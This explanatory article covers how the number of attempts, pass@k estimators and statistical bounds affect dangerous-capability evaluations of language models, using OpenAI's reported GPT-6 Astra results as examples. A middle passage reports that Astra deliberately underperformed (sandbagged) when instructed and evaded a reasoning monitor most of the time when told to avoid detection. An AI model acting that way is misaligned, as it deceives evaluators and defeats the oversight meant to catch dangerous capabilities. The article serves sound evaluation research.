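# Sample count and rare successes in eliciting dangerous capabilities from language models

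## What dangerous-capability tests measure and why rare successes count

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable serious harm, such as breaking into well-defended computers or helping somebody make a biological weapon. The companies that build large language models run these tests before releasing a model, and government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute run their own. If a developer finds a dangerous capability, it should add protections or hold the model back. Otherwise it may release the model. The tests therefore have to establish the most that a model can do. This is hard because a language model given the same task twice will often produce two different answers, and it may fail 999 times before it succeeds.

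### One task, many possible answers

A language model writes text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the network computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities, then adds it to the text and repeats the process. If there are only three possible tokens, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at a temperature of 1 are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At a temperature of 0.5, the top-scoring token's probability rises to 87 per cent and the lowest-scoring token's falls below 2 per cent. At a temperature of 2, the three probabilities are roughly 51, 31 and 19 per cent. As T approaches zero,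 the probability of drawing the top-scoring token approaches 100 per cent.

An answer to a hard problem may run to thousands of tokens, and one unlikely token near the start can lead the model to a different method and so to a different result. If the model works as an agent, issuing commands and reading their output, its environment adds further variation. A model therefore has a success probability on a task, p, rather than a fixed result. This probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the complete attempts that a verifier (the program or person that marks an attempt) would pass. It depends on the set-up as well as the model and the task, so a better prompt or an extra tool will change it.

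Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it by counting the passes in a limited number of attempts. Setting the temperature to zero makes a test more repeatable but doesn't solve this problem, because the single answer it produces may be a failure even when sampling at a higher temperature would sometimes produce a success.

### How a score becomes a release decision

Developers have written down what they will do with test results. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the safety policies that twelve AI companies published after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies. They recommend that such policies require a matching level of protection whenever a measurable indicator of risk reaches a threshold. But all twelve companies scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would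 tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" without specifying how to measure them. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety policy and provides for fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what would count as a violation remains unclear.

Developers use a low score to argue that a model lacks a dangerous capability, which Stelling and colleagues, following earlier writers, call an inability argument. This is one of the usual premises of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If the model does lack the capability, it hardly matters who uses it or how badly they behave. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on other arguments, such as that its safeguards would stop the harm.

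OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks capabilities in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In each area it defines a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for those that open a qualitatively new one. Severe harm means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company runs automated tests on every model the policy covers and sets "indicative thresholds" beforehand, which are scores that suggest a model may have reached High or Critical capability. An internal Safety Advisory Group receives the results. If the scores stay below these thresholds, the group may conclude that the model has neither High nor Critical capability and "recommend no further action", or it may ask for a deeper investigation with human experts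 or outside testers. Low scores therefore allow a release but do not require one.

OpenAI was rewriting the document in August 2026 because models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds the company had imagined, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The company has also begun checking models at more stages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees and another before its public release.

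OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the clearest recent case of a model crossing a threshold. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. *Path to Astra* (2026), dated 1 September, designated the model Critical, the company's first designation at this level. A model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and develop working exploits for them without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone.

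The evidence came from automated benchmarks and expert-led trials. Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a second set from 20 more recent vulnerabilities. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. Its "Critical" rating brought stricter controls during development, and OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers access to the model's advanced cyber abilities at first. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that in November the company gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and released it to vetted customers.

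OpenAI reached the opposite kind of verdict in biology. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, reports four current tests aimed at the Critical level. Astra passed the threshold on none of them, and OpenAI concluded that it need not treat the model as Critical in this area, though it kept the safeguards for High. This conclusion rests on testers not having seen Astra succeed, whereas the cyber verdict rests on things Astra did, which more testing could not undo.

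### Lower bounds and ceilings

A success in a test sets a lower bound on what the model can do, and a verifier can establish that bound by marking a single attempt. An upper bound is the much stronger claim that the model can do no more than this, whatever prompt or tools it gets and however often someone runs it. No finite set of attempts can establish that with certainty. Evaluators can at best make it probable by trying hard to get the model to do more.

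Elicitation is the work of bringing out the best performance a model is capable of. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists the common techniques. Evaluators write prompts that encourage the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They give it a command line or internet access, and they embed it in a scaffold, a program that feeds the model's output back to it and guides its next step. They also generate several answers and choose the best. The institute cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

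One of the Astra results shows how much a single choice of this kind can matter. OpenAI tested the model on 60 multiple-choice questions about the unwritten, practical knowledge needed for laboratory work in biology, with an indicative threshold of 80 per cent. Astra scored 63.33 per cent, but it had refused many of the questions or answered them only in part because of its safety training. When OpenAI counted every such response as a success, the score rose to 90 per cent. The model's answers were the same, but the change in scoring moved the result from well below the threshold to well above it. OpenAI calls the adjusted score a conservative upper bound. That is fair for refusals, since removing them could not raise the score any further, but the score does not bound the gains from any other change.

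A model might also score low on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI instructed Astra to do this on a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When the instructions also told Astra to avoid detection, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag when instructed to, but it doesn't show that Astra does so unprompted. Still, an evaluator who looks only at the score couldn't distinguish sandbagging from a lack of ability.

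Under its policy, OpenAI designs its tests to approximate what the adversary in its threat model could extract, so it uses the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available. It still regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use and misuse, because scaffolds and elicitation techniques keep improving.

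AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that evaluations give a lower bound on capability, when their whole point is to find an upper bound. The objection is sound, since a developer that recommends no further action because scores are low is treating those scores as an upper bound, whatever it calls them. Developers could respond by leaving a margin. The blogger thezvi argues in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that no team of testers can elicit everything that internet users will after release, so developers should extrapolate and set their thresholds accordingly. OpenAI commits to incorporating the uncertainty into its assessments, but the passage doesn't specify how large a margin to allow.

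OpenAI's reason is also incomplete. A measured ceiling can prove too low because techniques improve later, but also because the evaluators made too few attempts. The same model, with the same prompt and tools, may succeed on the eleventh attempt after the evaluators stopped at ten. The measures that OpenAI lists in that passage (settings, refusals, scaffolds) all serve to raise p, and none of them determines how many attempts the evaluators make.

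### Why one success in a thousand can matter

Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. On a task where p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 0.001, pass@10 is about 1%. An evaluator who makes ten attempts will therefore report a score of zero about 99% of the time. Whether that zero is seriously misleading depends on who else might try the task, how much time and money another attempt would take them, and whether they can recognise a success.

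If an attempt costs c, checking it costs v, and each attempt succeeds with probability p, the average cost of reaching a verified success is (c + v) / p. If an attempt costs one dollar and the check is automatic and free, as it may be for code that either works or doesn't, a one-in-a-thousand success costs about $1,000, which almost anyone with a motive could afford. If each check instead takes $5,000 of laboratory work, a success at the same rate costs about $5 million and takes about a thousand rounds of experiments, so for most purposes the model can't do the task.

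Checking matters even more when a task has several parts. If a task has two steps, each with a one in a hundred chance of success, an actor who can verify the first step before starting the second needs about 200 attempts on average, a hundred for each step, while an actor who learns only at the end whether both steps worked needs about 10,000. A low score on a long task is therefore little reassurance if an outsider can split the task into steps and check each one.

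Retrying is worth very little to someone who cannot recognise a success. On a question with four options, a blind guess has a one-in-four chance of being right, and 20 guesses will almost certainly include the right answer. That does not show knowledge, and it doesn't help a person who cannot tell which guess was right. Real actors lie somewhere between this case and the free automatic check. The AI Security Institute notes that malicious actors differ in their computing resources and in the expertise needed to assess a model's outputs, and it uses elicitation experiments to relate a model's capabilities to what different kinds of actor could extract. A thousand attempts by an expert with an automatic test pose a different threat from a thousand by a novice without one, even though the success probability p is the same.

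Rare successes also count for less when a failed attempt can make later ones harder. A failed attack on a live system may alert its defenders and make a second attempt harder. A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch for repeated attempts at a harmful task and cut off the account. OpenAI lists such monitoring among its possible safeguards. This safeguard no longer works once a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), because anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model unobserved as often as they like.

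One of OpenAI's measurements already accounts for an actor who keeps trying. To test Astra against jailbreaks, prompts that try to get past a model's refusals, OpenAI gives an automated attacker n attempts and counts the defence as successful only if the model avoids unsafe assistance in all of them. A model that gives unsafe assistance once in a thousand attempts looks excellent when n is one and poor when n is several thousand. The same reasoning applies to capabilities wherever it is easy to retry and to recognise success.

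### From rare to reliable

Drawing more attempts from a model does not change the success rate p, but training can raise it. In reinforcement learning, which OpenAI uses to teach its reasoning models to reason, the model makes many attempts at many tasks, a verifier marks each one, and the training procedure adjusts the network to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely. The next round starts from a higher p and so produces more successes to reinforce. A success that came once in a thousand attempts may in this way become the usual result, and an earlier test that found no successes would then no longer describe the model. If every attempt at a task fails, however, the procedure has no successes to reinforce. This is a particular concern for methods such as GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which score each attempt against other attempts at the same task.

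Two choices that look like technical details therefore strongly affect what happens to a rare success. The first is the number of attempts, which determines whether evaluators see the success in a test and whether there is anything to reinforce in training. The second is how rewards are scaled. Scaling converts the verifier's scores into the size of each adjustment, so it determines how strongly one success among many failures changes the model.

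## The chance of seeing a rare success in a given number of attempts

The formula for pass@k comes from counting failures. If one attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. Two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p)², provided that the first has no effect on the second, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one of them succeeds, so

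pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a success comes once in a thousand attempts, the chance of seeing at least one is about 1% with ten attempts, 9.5% with 100 and 63% with 1,000. A run of 1,000 attempts produces one success on average, but about 37% of such runs contain none, another 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of seeing no successes in k attempts is (1 − p)^k. An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one success needs that figure to be no more than 0.05, which takes ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) attempts, or 2,995 when rounded up for p = 0.001.

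| Success probability p | pass@10 | pass@100 | pass@1,000 | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

When the chance p of success on each attempt is small, the chance of seeing at least one success in k attempts depends almost entirely on the product of k and p, so a success that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many attempts for the same chance of seeing it.

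The formula assumes that every attempt starts afresh with the same p. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that this excludes methods in which later attempts build on earlier ones, such as having a model reflect on its mistakes, repair its code using error messages, or adapt a jailbreak prompt to the last refusal. An agent that has read the log of its failed first attempt has a different p on its second, quite possibly a higher one. Results from fresh attempts may therefore understate what a persistent user can elicit.

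### Estimating pass@k from recorded attempts

The simplest way to estimate pass@k is to make k attempts at each task and report the share of tasks with at least one pass, but the result varies a lot from run to run. The estimator that most researchers now use comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's Codex model and a set of 164 programming problems called HumanEval. They made n = 200 attempts at each problem, counted the c attempts that passed its automatic tests, and computed, for values of k up to 100,

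pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways of choosing b things from a. The denominator counts every way of picking k of the n recorded attempts, and the numerator counts the picks that contain only failures. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100.

This estimator is unbiased, which means its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Chen and colleagues prove this with algebra, but a shorter argument also works. Before the experiment starts, the probability that any particular k of the n attempts will all fail is (1 − p)^k. The fraction in the formula is an average over all sets of k attempts, so its expected value is also (1 − p)^k.

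Substituting c/n for p in the first formula avoids the combinatorics but underestimates pass@k. Suppose that 2 of 100 attempts succeed and k is 10. A random pick of ten attempts misses the first success with probability 90/100 and then misses the second with probability 89/99, so the unbiased estimate is 1 − (90 × 89)/(100 × 99), or 19.1%. The shortcut gives 1 − 0.98^10, or 18.3%, because it treats the ten attempts as drawn with replacement, so a single failure could be counted more than once. The error is easiest to see when n and k are equal. If one of ten attempts succeeded, the ten attempts did produce a success, but the shortcut puts pass@10 at 65%.

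The shortcut underestimates pass@k on average, even though it gives the right answer, 18.3%, when p is 2% and a run of 100 attempts contains exactly two successes. Another run might contain no successes, or five. Because the curve of pass@k flattens as p rises, overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it. With p at 2%, the shortcut averages about 17.6% over many runs, while the unbiased estimator averages 18.3%. Chen and colleagues found that the gap doesn't fully close even when n is more than five times k, so a model can appear to improve merely because someone sampled it more.

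For a single task, though, this bias is small beside the noise. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, complained that pass@k has no closed formula for its variance, but *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gives an exact one. Writing h(c) for the unbiased estimate after c successes, the standard error is

SE = √( Σ h(c)² · C(n, c) · p^c · (1 − p)^(n−c) − (1 − (1 − p)^k)² )

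with the sum running over every c from 0 to n. For 100 attempts, p at 2% and k at 10, it comes to about 12 percentage points, on a true value of 18.3%. Averaging over many tasks shrinks the noise but leaves the bias where it was. On 164 tasks like this one the standard error would fall below one point, about the size of the shortcut's bias.

*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) concludes that an n of two to four times k gives a sufficiently stable estimate. On a benchmark of 974 programming problems, its worst-case margin of error was about two points or less. But a dangerous-capability evaluation may have only a handful of tasks, and the evaluators may care about one in particular. The same ratio of n to k then gives a far less certain estimate.

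### Why the average score is not enough

A benchmark's pass@k is the average of its tasks' pass@k values, and it can't be calculated from the average single-attempt score alone. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 tasks on a single attempt. Its average single-attempt score is 1%, and its pass@100 is 63%. Another model always solves one of the tasks and never solves the other 99. Its average single-attempt score is also 1%, but its pass@100 is still 1%, because more attempts don't help on tasks it can't solve.

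If a developer publishes only an average single-attempt score of 1%, the share of tasks that somebody could solve in 100 attempts might be anything from 1% to 63%. pass@100 can't be lower than the single-attempt score, and it is highest when every task has the same p, because the curve of pass@100 against p flattens as p rises. Publishing the number of successes on each task would narrow the range considerably.

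Hariri and colleagues recommend replacing pass@k. They start from a prior, an assumption about how likely each value of p is before the test, and update it with the results to get an estimate of p and an interval around it. In their experiments with eleven models on competition mathematics, this method reached a stable ranking sooner than pass@k did. On one set of problems it took about 27 attempts per question on average, against 48 for pass@k. However, they prove that with a uniform prior (every value of p equally likely beforehand) their method ranks models in the same order as average accuracy, so it would rank the two models above as tied. That is acceptable for a leaderboard but not for a safety assessment, where we need to tell them apart.

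### What zero successes allow one to say

If none of n attempts succeeds, the best-fitting value of p is zero, but many other values would have produced the same result reasonably often. To find the largest of them, evaluators ask how high p could be before n straight failures became a surprise. Taking a 5% chance as the limit, they solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives an exact 95% upper bound:

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

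After five failures the bound is 45%, and after ten it is 26%, so ten failures are still compatible with a model that succeeds on one attempt in four. For larger n the bound is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. This "rule of three" gives 3% after 100 failures and 0.3% after 1,000. Doctors have long used it to judge what they can conclude when no patient in a small trial has had a complication. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand with the classic warning that zero events do not show zero risk.

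The bound applies to a single attempt, but a user may be able to retry. If the evaluator saw n failures and no successes, the pass@k formula gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(k/n) on the user's chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts. If both make ten attempts, the bound is 95%, so the evaluator's ten failures rule out almost nothing about the user's chance of success. To lower the bound to 5%, the evaluator must make about 58 times as many attempts as the user will, all of them failures. For a user who tries 100 times, that is more than 5,800 failures in a row.

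Pooling tasks gives a tighter bound only on the average success rate. Suppose a model fails all five attempts at each of 30 tasks. At the same confidence, the 150 failures together show that p averages no more than 2% across the tasks, but the bound on any particular task is still 45%. Readers can't compute either bound from "0%" alone, because they also need to know what was counted. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) found that this differs between developers. OpenAI's published zero referred to repeated attempts at one task, Anthropic's to the number of tasks left unsolved after 30 attempts each, and Google's to challenges with between 5 and 30 attempts depending on their complexity.

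Some evaluators prefer to decide in advance how small a p they can ignore. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) analyses a rule that stops after enough consecutive failures to put the 95% bound below a chosen tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.5%, a task whose true p is 1% is judged practically impossible only about 0.25% of the time. But the rule supports only the claim that p is below the tolerance, and a tolerance of 0.5% offers little assurance against someone who can make thousands of attempts. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes software that ends a test once its estimate has settled. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, the software multiplies the width of the interval by five before deciding whether to stop, so the test runs longer when a rare success might still turn up.

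A result of zero successes can also be used to compare two possible success rates. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) does this for harmful outputs, comparing one rate with another half as high. After 520 tests without a harmful output, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall to about 7% of what they were, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the odds fall only to 77% of what they were, so the same result is nearly worthless as evidence when harmful outputs are rare. The same calculation applies to capabilities.

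### Intervals from small numbers of attempts

The error bars researchers usually report make a result of zero successes look much more certain than it is. They rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of large samples approximately follow a bell curve, and their standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate and n is the number of attempts. When p̂ is zero, the standard error is also zero, and the interval shrinks to a point. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested such intervals on 80,000 simulated evaluations. Even with 100 data points, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and they performed worse on smaller samples.

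Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, a standard correction for proportions, or a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior. They consider the intervals from the exact method, which gave the 45% and 26% bounds above, wider than necessary. The gain is small, since after ten failures the Bayesian upper bound is about 24% instead of 26%. Unlike the exact bound, the Bayesian one allows someone who accepts the prior to say that p has a 95% probability of being below that value. But a uniform prior treats p as equally likely to be above or below one half, which is a strange assumption for a task chosen for its difficulty, and with only ten attempts the prior still noticeably affects the result.

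Another approach borrows information from other tasks. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, assume that the success probabilities of all the tasks in a benchmark come from a common distribution, which they fit to the observed counts. They use this distribution to compute pass@k and an interval around it, even when k is larger than the number of attempts. They tested the method with 20 models on 30 competition mathematics problems, using five attempts per problem to estimate performance over 60 attempts. Every interval contained the value from 80 attempts, but the intervals were 25 to 30 points wide. The tests also covered only mathematics and science questions, on which models often succeed. Tironi and colleagues prefer the direct estimator when there are at least k attempts.

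Beyond that point, the estimate depends on the assumed distribution. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (Singh, 2026) shows that 16 attempts per task can leave the remaining failure rate at k = 1,000 uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600, so extending the curve by fitting a power law may be unreliable.

### How temperature and prompts spread the attempts

All these calculations take p as given, but p depends partly on the evaluator's settings, and the best settings for one attempt differ from the best for many. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues found that pass@1 was highest at a temperature of 0.2 and pass@100 was highest at 0.8. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied. This makes the model somewhat less reliable on tasks it can already do, but pass@k requires only one success, and on hard tasks a more unusual attempt may be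 the one that works.

For example, suppose that at a low temperature a model solves an easy task 90% of the time and a hard one 0.01% of the time, and that at a higher temperature the rates are 60% and 2%. With one attempt at each task, the average success rate is 45% at the low temperature and 31% at the higher one. With 100 attempts at each, the low temperature reaches only about 50%, because the model still has about a 1% chance of solving the hard task, while the higher temperature reaches 93%. An evaluator who sets the temperature for the best single-attempt score may therefore be measuring the wrong p for a user who retries. Too high a temperature produces nonsense, so evaluators have to try several values to find the best one for a given k.

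Prompts matter in a similar way, because an evaluator who uses only one prompt can miss a success no matter how many attempts they make. Suppose there are ten ways to word a task, nine of which never lead to a success and one of which does so 1% of the time. An evaluator who picks one wording at random and makes 1,000 attempts has a 10% chance of seeing a success. Splitting the 1,000 attempts evenly among the ten wordings raises that chance to 63%. An evaluator who picks only a wording that never works will also report an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, which is correct for that wording but doesn't hold for a user who chooses another. Kaur adds that a different scoring rule or threat model can also change the measured rate, even if the model stays the same.

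Tironi and colleagues offer a way to study how much success rates vary between prompts using relatively few graded answers. They apply their statistical model to prompts instead of tasks and estimate how scores are spread across the prompts. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, 300 graded answers were enough to estimate that spread with an average error of 3.7 points, compared with 8.5 for a comparable older method. These experiments measured overall scores on ordinary benchmarks, so they don't show how much the rate of a one-in-a-thousand success varies between prompts.

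### Does repeated sampling reward guessing?

A common objection to pass@k is that with enough attempts a model can pass by luck. Ten blind guesses at a four-option question have a 94% chance (1 − 0.75^10) of including the right answer. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Pass@k* that a model reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 attempts on a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. They argue that such a score does not separate ability from chance.

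Whether a rare success is evidence of capability depends on how easily a guess can satisfy the verifier. Answers in AIME, an American math competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a uniformly random guess is right once in a thousand times on average, and a success rate of 0.1% could be luck. A random string of characters has practically no chance of breaking into a computer, so a single working exploit in 1,000 attempts is good evidence that the model can produce one. Dangerous-capability evaluations include both kinds of task, since biology tests are often multiple-choice while cyber tests usually require a working solution.

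The simplest of several proposed corrections is to drop questions that are easy to guess. *ProxyThinker* (2025) removes every multiple-choice problem from a visual mathematics benchmark before computing pass@k. Another correction is to limit k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) stops at 32 because larger values give flawed reasoning more chances to reach the answer by luck. Neither the problem of lucky answers nor the limit of 32 fits safety testing well, because ten attempts are already too many for a four-option question and 32 are far too few to find a one-in-a-thousand exploit.

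Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure called Cover@τ, the fraction of tasks on which the model's success probability is at least τ. Setting τ somewhat above the guessing rate, such as 30% for four-option questions, removes most of the credit for luck. They prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, with weights k(1 − τ)^(k−1), so a large k puts nearly all the weight on tasks that the model rarely solves. They see this as a flaw, but it is the reason to use pass@k when looking for rare dangerous successes. A threshold of 20%, one of the two they report, would remove every such success from the results.

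A better measure would keep the rare successes and discard only those reached by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) attempts this with CoT-Pass@K, which uses the same estimator but counts an attempt only if both the final answer and the written reasoning are correct. A second language model judges the reasoning. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges notice errors. They took 720 correct solutions and changed one number in the middle of each, leaving the final answer intact. Three judges had accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the original solutions, and they accepted 93%, 98% and 92% of the altered ones.

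Two of the judges mainly checked whether the reasoning and the final answer agreed. The third, which CoT-Pass@K uses, accepted most wrong answers as well. Taşaltı and colleagues also found that the average gap between pass@k and CoT-Pass@K was 19.7 points for an older generation of models but only 4.1 for a newer one. Because the judges were so lenient, the smaller gap can't show that newer models guess less.

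*Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) makes a related criticism about agents that operate a computer. It points out that if the test environment never changes, pass@k equals the success rate of a program that blindly replays one stored, successful sequence of actions. That makes pass@k a poor guide to whether an agent will work reliably for a customer whose screen looks different each day. This matters less in a test of hacking, where an intruder may need only one sequence that works against many identical systems, provided he can tell which of the k attempts succeeded.

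## Estimating successes too rare to sample

To bound a persistent user's chance of success, an evaluator has to make far more attempts than the user will. Few evaluators can do that when each attempt takes an agent hours. Researchers have looked for ways to predict performance at thousands of attempts from a few dozen. Each method substitutes an assumption for the missing data, and its forecasts fail when that assumption is wrong.

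### How far repeated attempts can raise a score

Much of this work builds on *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), which measured coverage, another name for pass@k averaged over tasks, with up to 10,000 attempts per task. Google's Gemma-2B, a small open model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt each and 7.1% with 10,000. On competition mathematics, the even smaller Pythia-160M rose from 0.27% to 57%, though lucky guesses may account for part of the rise because Brown and colleagues marked only the final answers. No Pythia model of any size solved any of the programming problems, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

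Repeated attempts can also be cheap. On a set of real software bugs, five attempts from the inexpensive DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6%, while one attempt from Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% and cost almost five times as much as all five. Unit tests checked these answers automatically, and the gains from repeated attempts nearly vanished without such a check. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage of the mathematics problems rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. But when Brown and colleagues had to pick one answer by majority vote or with a scoring model, accuracy rose by at most about one point over the same range, from 40.5% to 41.4%.

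Most of their curves roughly followed the formula

coverage ≈ exp(−A · k^(−B))

where k is the number of attempts and A and B are positive constants fitted to each model and set of tasks. Once coverage is high, the share of tasks still unsolved is approximately A · k^(−B). This is a power law, which means that every tenfold increase in attempts multiplies the unsolved share by the same factor. An evaluator who trusted it could measure the curve up to 100 attempts and extend it to 10,000. But Brown and colleagues found that the fit was less exact than the well-known scaling laws for training, and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs it was poor.

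### Why failures fall as a power law

The power law is surprising because the chance that all k attempts at a single task fail, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, which is much faster. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed this exponential fall on each of 128 mathematics problems and each of 159 prompts that ask a model for harmful content. The average over the problems still followed a power law, as did the average over the prompts for most models.

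They explain the difference by the spread of success probabilities across tasks. After k attempts, a model has probably solved most tasks whose success probability p is well above 1/k and few whose p is well below it, so the unsolved share depends mainly on how many tasks have a p smaller than about 1/k. If the task set contains enough increasingly hard tasks, some always remain unsolved, even though the failure rate on each one falls exponentially with k.

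A Beta distribution makes this precise. It is a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1, with density

f(p) = p^(a−1) · (1 − p)^(b−1) / B(a, b)

where B(a, b) is the constant that makes the total probability equal to 1. The parameter a governs the curve near p = 0, and when a is less than 1 the density rises steeply towards zero, so there are many very hard tasks. The expected unsolved share U after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k over this distribution. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k just raises the exponent b − 1 to b + k − 1, so

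U(k) = B(a, b + k) / B(a, b)

The constant B(a, b) equals Γ(a)Γ(b)/Γ(a + b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to numbers that are not whole. Substituting gives

U(k) = [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · [Γ(b + k) / Γ(a + b + k)] ≈ [Γ(a + b) / Γ(b)] · k^(−a)

because the ratio containing k approaches k^(−a) as k grows. The parameter b affects the height of the curve, but only a determines how fast it falls in the long run.

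With a = 0.5 and b = 1, the unsolved share is 27% after ten attempts, 8.8% after 100 and 2.8% after 1,000. Each tenfold increase in attempts reduces the unsolved share to about a third of its previous value (10^(−0.5) is 0.32). Halving the unsolved share takes about 2^(1/a) times as many attempts, which is four times as many when a is 0.5 but about 1,000 times as many when a is 0.1.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove that any distribution whose density behaves like p^(a−1) near zero, not just the Beta distribution, produces a power law with exponent a, and that, under mild conditions, a power law implies such a density. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) proves that if the density shrinks fast enough near zero, so that very hard tasks are almost absent, failures fall faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues had seen an example in Llama 3 8B Instruct, where every harmful prompt succeeded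 within the permitted attempts and there was no group of very resistant prompts to slow the decline in failures.

### Predicting the curve from a small budget

The simplest way to forecast pass@k at large k is to plot it for small k on logarithmic axes, fit a straight line and extend it. Kazdan and colleagues identify several faults in this method. The points on the plot all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. On a single task with some successes and some failures, the estimate for one k determines the estimates for all the others. Some points are also noisier than others, but ordinary regression treats them as equally reliable.

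A worse problem is that the early part of a curve may follow a different law from the rest. Suppose the share of tasks still unsolved after k attempts is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.1. The first term dominates at small k, but the second falls much more slowly and dominates later. On log-log axes, a straight line through the values at one and ten attempts predicts that 0.24% of tasks remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 2.6%, about eleven times as high. Collecting more data at small k wouldn't help, because the slow term contributes so little there.

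Kazdan and colleagues also found that fitted lines often predicted pass rates above 100%, which they had to cap. This problem comes from the version they describe, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k itself. Brown and colleagues' formula can't exceed 100% as long as A and B are positive.

Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed fitting the distribution of success probabilities instead of the curve. They computed each task's observed success rate, sorted the rates into bins and chose the distribution that best matched the bins. On synthetic data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of line fitting. According to Kazdan and colleagues, however, the binning puts too much weight on very hard tasks, so the method consistently underestimates pass@k at large k. In a safety assessment, this error would make a model look less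 dangerous than it is.

Their replacement works directly with the counts. If success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, the chance of c successes in n attempts at a task is

P(c) = C(n, c) · B(c + a, n − c + b) / B(a, b)

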